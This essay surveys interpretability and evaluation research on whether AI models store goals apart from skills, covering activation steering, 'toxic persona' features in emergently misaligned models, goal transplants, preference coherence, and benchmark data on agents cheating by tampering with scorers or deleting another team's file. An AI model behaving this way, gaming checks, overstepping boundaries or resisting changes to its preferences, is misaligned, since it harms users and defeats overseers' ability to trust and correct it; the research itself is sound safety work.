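Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior while barely changing its test scores, but this doesn't show whether the network stores its goals and skills separately. To find out, researchers record a network's internal activity on different inputs and look for a pattern that tracks some trait. Then they change the pattern and see what else changes.

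### Directions in activation space

A network's activity consists of activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each input while its weights stay the same. A language model computes a list of thousands of activations for each token at each layer, and researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a set of fixed proportions in which the numbers change.

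Suppose a network had only two activations, which average (4, 3) when it writes cruel answers and (1, −1) when it writes kind ones. The difference, (3, 4), points from kindness to cruelty. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). A new answer with activations (2, 6) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6 along this direction. Steering the network means adding some amount of the direction to its activations or subtracting some. Ablation means removing the component along the direction. In this example, subtracting 6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 6) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has a component of 0 along the direction.

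Suppose the same two activations also carry the answer to a sum. If later layers read the answer along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the cruelty direction, the value is 2 both before and after the ablation. If they read it from the second activation alone, the ablation reduces the value from 6 to 1.2, so removing the cruelty also makes the arithmetic wrong.

### The cheese in the maze

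Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal in one of these networks. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The network therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and its surroundings influenced which one it pursued.

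The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, high activations marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, corresponding to a place with no cheese. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese, and still found its way around the walls without retraining.

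Mini and colleagues could only partly control the network. The edit sometimes failed to redirect it, and places far from its usual route to the corner were harder to target. They scored each method by the typical probability of each step on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

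This is good evidence that one set of navigation skills can serve several targets, but the edit may have changed something closer to a belief than a desire. A channel that marks where the cheese is gives the network information about the maze. A network that still had the goal of reaching the cheese, but wrongly represented it as being in the bottom left, would go there too. Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and found that this often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. Clearer evidence of a new goal would be a network that still represented where the cheese was but went to something else.

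### Characters inside language models

Researchers have no convenient map of a language model's goals, so they have mostly looked for character traits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set, in this case 64 at a time from 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behavior.

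The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Its activity rose when as little as 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, which was too few for any misconduct to show up on the usual test.

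To limit the damage from steering, the researchers kept incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. This is a weak check on ability, because a coherent answer can be wrong. More usefully, they found that steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Steering with a direction linked to sarcasm did increase factual errors, but that needn't mean the model knew less, since a satirist who gives absurd advice usually knows the right answer.

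To find one of Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, a researcher needs only to describe a trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The method averages the activations for each of two contrasting groups of answers and takes the difference, as in the example of cruelty. Developers can then watch for the trait or subtract the vector to suppress it. But according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), when the persona-vectors researchers penalised a trait's direction during training, the network learned to represent the trait along other directions.

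Models trained on different kinds of bad advice seem to change in similar ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, describe work from 2025 by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misconduct from one model to another. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts responsible in three versions of a small Qwen model. They examined 368 attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Three heads were among the top five in every version. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model:

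| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers, out of 144 | Maths answers right, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% → 22.9% | 109 → 115 | 22 → 21 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% → 12.5% | 118 → 132 | 20 → 21 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% → 11.1% | 113 → 132 | 22 → 22 |

Replacing randomly chosen heads had much less effect. This supports separation, because misconduct fell sharply while the maths scores barely changed. But a test of thirty elementary questions could miss a sizeable loss of ability, and the misconduct test used only nine prompts.

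Nadaf's experiments on a larger Qwen model suggest that the skill of giving bad advice may be harder to preserve when misalignment is removed. Nadaf had the original model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and extracted four directions at each chosen layer from the differences between the two readings. Adding these directions to the original model raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4 per cent. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. However, with the extracted directions removed, the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice.

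In another experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing a set of weight directions that the misaligned models had in common. This slightly reduced a measure of misconduct, but a measure of how well the model could portray a capable, malicious author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. A random restriction of the same size didn't cause such a drop. Portraying a villain is a skill that novelists have without being villains. But if a model misbehaves by playing a character, its ability to play the character and its tendency to do so may depend on the same weights. Nadaf didn't run a general test of ability on the model whose misconduct fell to zero, and acknowledges that the treatment might have removed its ability to represent any character.

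### What steering does to test scores

Studies have found mixed effects of steering on general ability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which steering at modest strength lowered scores by a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It also reports that the same vector can strongly affect some inputs but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along directions for moral concerns and found that MMLU scores fell little, if at all, across the main range of strengths.

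The losses can also be severe. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be "educational" reduced its accuracy from 66.1 to 24.7 per cent. The paper attributes such losses mainly to the way steering interferes with activations, not to the behaviour it encourages. If so, the losses are poor evidence that the trait and the ability are linked within the model.

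Gentler methods are therefore a better test. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered only selected attention heads, which generally changed a model's personality with little loss of ability. The method's advantage over cruder ones was less consistent when it pushed models towards harmful characters. The paper infers that the circuits behind harmful answers partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. One good method is enough to show that a trait can change without affecting ability, so the successes are stronger evidence than the failures, but they cover only the traits and abilities tested.

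### Moral value and the grammar of a sentence

A network may also fail to separate different kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and gave each sentence four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. Each sentence in a second set mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch costing $25 or $7,500. People distinguished morality from grammar, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05.

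In the first test, which was behavioural, models rated the sentences for grammar and the objects for value. The table shows how those ratings correlated with the appropriate standard for each and with people's moral ratings of the sentences.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and morality | Value ratings and real prices | Value ratings and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
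| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

When rating grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about spending one's savings on clean water for villages. This influence of moral content was mostly one-way, since bad grammar and cheap objects hardly affected the models' moral ratings.

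For the geometric test, Cho and colleagues used separate examples to find a direction for each kind of value. They calculated the moral direction, for example, by subtracting the average for 48 bad actions from the average for 48 good ones. They then measured how far each of the 68 test sentences lay along the moral and grammatical directions. If the network kept the two kinds of value apart, these positions should have been unrelated, but in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B their correlation reached 0.75.

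Two directions can lie close together without affecting what a model does, so Cho and colleagues also intervened on the moral direction while models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted the direction twice, which reverses it. In the two-number example, this turns (2, 6) into (−5.2, −3.6). The grammar ratings became more accurate, and in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation between value ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Reversing value directions didn't affect ratings of unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. The grammar ratings may have improved, rather than becoming distorted the other way, because the network also carries moral information elsewhere, which partly cancelled the reversal.

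The study mainly shows that models can mix different kinds of value, and it measures how they rate things, not what they pursue. The grammar result still bears on skill, because judging whether a sentence is well formed is a linguistic ability, and moral content made some models worse at it. But the ablation suggests that these models had more of the ability than they showed, or, in Harding and Sharadin's terms, that the moral content impaired their performance more than their competence. The mixing is also not inevitable, since Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano rated grammar almost as people did.

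Cho and colleagues suspect that the same mixing explains emergent misalignment. If a network represents many kinds of "good" close together, training that reverses one of them may reverse others too. They haven't yet tested this.

### What would count as a separate goal

By the least demanding standard, something has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts what it does. We can predict a river's course fairly well by saying that it wants to reach the sea, though nothing in the river represents the sea. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite goals can predict the same behaviour equally well.

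A pattern that researchers can adjust is better evidence, because adjusting it shows that it affects the network's behavior. But the pattern still may not be a goal. Coffee may make a chess player more aggressive, but this doesn't show that her brain stores the aim of winning separately. A programmer could add an adjustable preference for left turns to a route planner that only looks up saved routes, and the program would still have no stored destination. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which tested persona vectors on open models, concludes that they work less like sliders than like a map of what training has encouraged or resisted.

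The most demanding test is whether an engineer can swap one part of a network so that it uses its existing skills to pursue a new target. Wentworth's proposal to give a network's search a new target requires a part that can be swapped this way. A successful swap is stronger evidence than a reduced trait because damage to a network may well make it less malicious, but is very unlikely to make it pursue a particular new aim competently. For the same reason, producing a trait by adding a direction is better evidence than suppressing a trait, though it only increases that trait and doesn't let the engineer give the network any goal they choose.

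Finding information about a goal inside a network isn't enough either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. A small network trained to read the model's activations could recover a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were. But editing one layer at the tokens used to decode the map did not change the model's behaviour. Only edits across all layers at certain tokens did.

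In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came closer to a swap. They gave a Qwen coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for a representation of the next task. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, they counted a representation as a goal only if it appeared before the action, allowed different means in different surroundings, and lasted while the action continued. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output met these conditions. When they transplanted this output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same task in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time, although they counted partial versions as successes.

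Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. In this kind of network, passing information from one token to a later one uses up a layer. The model has 64 layers and the goal becomes readable only after about the fortieth, so a chain of such steps could carry it through at most 24 tokens, yet it often lasted more than 30. When the researchers changed what 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. The evidence that the same heads track progress was weaker. Transplanting the progress information produced the predicted task 57 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for random heads.

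This is much like giving a route planner a new destination. The goal is in the prompt, the programming skill is in the weights, and the model applies the same skill to whichever task the heads read. But the goals that Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced were small steps in a user's instructions, which anyone could have changed by rewriting the prompt. The model's tendency to follow the prompt is closer to a final goal, and it did not change.

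## Whether goals shift as models grow more capable

To investigate whether the models that companies build tend to acquire particular goals as they become more capable, researchers compare many models, measuring how capable each one is and what it prefers or does. Experiments on one network aren't enough to answer this question, because they show what an engineer can change in that network.

### More consistent preferences

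In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, receiving $10, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

They then looked for a utility function that would account for each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility, μ(*x*), and a variance, σ²(*x*), for how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

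P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the kayak has an average utility of 1.0, the $10 has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6, or 1, and the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time. The better the fitted utilities match a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

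Models that scored higher on the MMLU knowledge test had more coherent preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (kayak over money, money over parrot, parrot over kayak) in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent of groups. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

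This fits Taylor's argument that a more capable agent will notice circular preferences and remove them. But consistency doesn't favour one goal over another, since the honest chess player and the bribed one can both have consistent preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and were less willing to have their strongest preferences reversed in future. Their attitude to non-coercive power showed no trend. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities grow more similar because large models learn from overlapping text, so the similarity may not be evidence that intelligence leads to shared goals. They also showed that retraining can change these preferences. After they fine-tuned a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the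 assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

The measured preferences may depend on the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always says "A" comes out as indifferent. But a small model may then look indifferent because it can't handle the question format, and part of the rise in coherence could come from models getting better at answering such questions. Swapping the order also doesn't account for other changes in wording, which can have large effects. When Sehwag and colleagues gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names, one model used them almost four times as often. Finally, a model's stated preferences may not predict what it does when it has tools and a task to finish.

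### Consistent and random errors

A model with stable preferences could still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, but it has a variance of 9. Its error is also 9, and its incoherence is 1. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.)

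Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result was that the random share of the errors grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared within single questions, so it can't be fully explained by harder questions taking longer. When they divided the answers to each science question at the median length of reasoning, the longer answers had a larger random share of errors, though average accuracy was about the same.

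Larger Qwen3 models did better at every level of difficulty. Their incoherence, the share of their error that is random, fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. A model can improve while becoming more incoherent if its squared bias falls by a larger proportion than its variance. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, total error drops from 16 to 4 while incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

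In a simpler experiment, networks of several sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Greater size seems to have helped the networks aim for the lowest point more than it helped them reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures by advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence is limited because bias doesn't measure the will. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a false belief. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either. A bribed chess player might give away a rook in one game and overlook a checkmate in the next, but she loses both, so whether she looks coherent depends on whether we compare her moves or her results. Hägele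 and colleagues also say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if there were one.

Random errors are sometimes easier to fix than systematic ones. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter, though it leaves the bias unchanged. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

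The two studies seem to point in opposite directions, since one finds larger models more coherent and the other finds them sometimes less so. But they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's quick choices fit into a single ranking, and Hägele and colleagues tested whether it gets the same result each time it does a task. An honest chess player always prefers winning and may still blunder differently in every game. (Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score measures something else again, how fully a model uses its skills.)

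The two studies would give conflicting predictions about whether a capable agent will act on a stable ranking of outcomes during hours of work, but neither tested this. They overlap most on questions about a model's own future. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected, while Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more strongly opposed to having their preferences changed. Repeating the forced choices after long reasoning would show whether the rankings remain stable.

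### Cheating and ability

Neither study measured how often models break the rules while working. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

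Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One measure of ability is the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), except Gemini 4 Neon's, which comes from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

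| Model | Runs with cheating | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | about 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 61 |

Neon is about as capable as Astra by this measure but cheated ten times as often. Sol, the least capable of the four, cheated less than Opus or Neon. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index, cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. Among the strongest models, capability is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats. Their order by cheating rate is also uncertain, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

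Over a wider range of capability, weaker models seem to cheat more. Gray Swan's test included four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. In late October the best models with released weights scored 32 on the index, and the best one whose weights were still to be released scored 46. Gemini 3.8 Flash is probably well behind Neon too. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the index, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a comparison by OpenAI in which it beat Flash and other rivals on most tests.

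But Grok 4.7 fits this pattern less well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it did slightly better than Carbon on a test of office work. It cheated in 50.9 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, while no Gemini 4 model exceeded 19.5 per cent.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking exercises and found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute infers in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on its ability.

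### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

A model's ability can affect its cheating score without affecting its inclination to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A stronger model may therefore cheat less only because it can do more of the tasks honestly. A fair comparison would give each model tasks that are equally hard for it. A more capable model may also be better at hiding its cheating, which would make its score misleadingly low.

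The scores also depend on how people run the models. Kouremetis (2026) reports in *Every Model Cheats* that stricter instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate across 22 models from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. Ability scores vary too. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index in October at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, so a cheating rate measured at one setting may not correspond to an ability score measured at another.

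Safety training is a more serious problem for these comparisons. Companies have reason to give their strongest models more of it, and this alone could produce a correlation between ability and honesty. Suppose ability has no effect on cheating, every model starts out cheating 40 per cent of the time, and each round of safety training halves the rate. If a company gives its small model one round and its large model four, the small model will cheat 20 per cent of the time and the large one 2.5 per cent. Someone who saw only the finished models might conclude that intelligence had made the large one more honest.

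The sample is also small, and many of its models are closely related. Gray Swan tested 20 models on cheating, and the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from one company often share data and training methods, so those seven results may reflect two companies' habits more than seven independent cases. The companies are also all trying to build roughly the same thing, a helpful assistant that customers will pay for. The sample therefore covers a tiny part of the range of goals that Bostrom had in mind, which includes goals as narrow as only counting grains of sand.

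Even a perfect correlation between capability and good behavior would not refute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. If the more capable model always cheated less among the next hundred models, it could still be possible to build a highly capable model that cheats, and a single example would prove it. Evidence can more easily count against the strong form of the thesis, which denies that strange goals bring any special difficulty. It would count against the strong form if developers put equal skill and effort into building capable models with good goals and with bad ones, and kept failing only with the bad ones.

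A correlation between capability and good behavior could be very useful for predicting how models will behave, but how far to trust it depends on its cause. If safety training makes the stronger models behave better, the pattern may fail when a company skips that training or a thief retrains a stolen model. If capability itself causes the improvement, the pattern should hold in those cases too. A developer could distinguish these causes by giving models of several sizes the same safety training, giving models of one size different kinds of safety training, and testing all of them on tasks matched to their ability.
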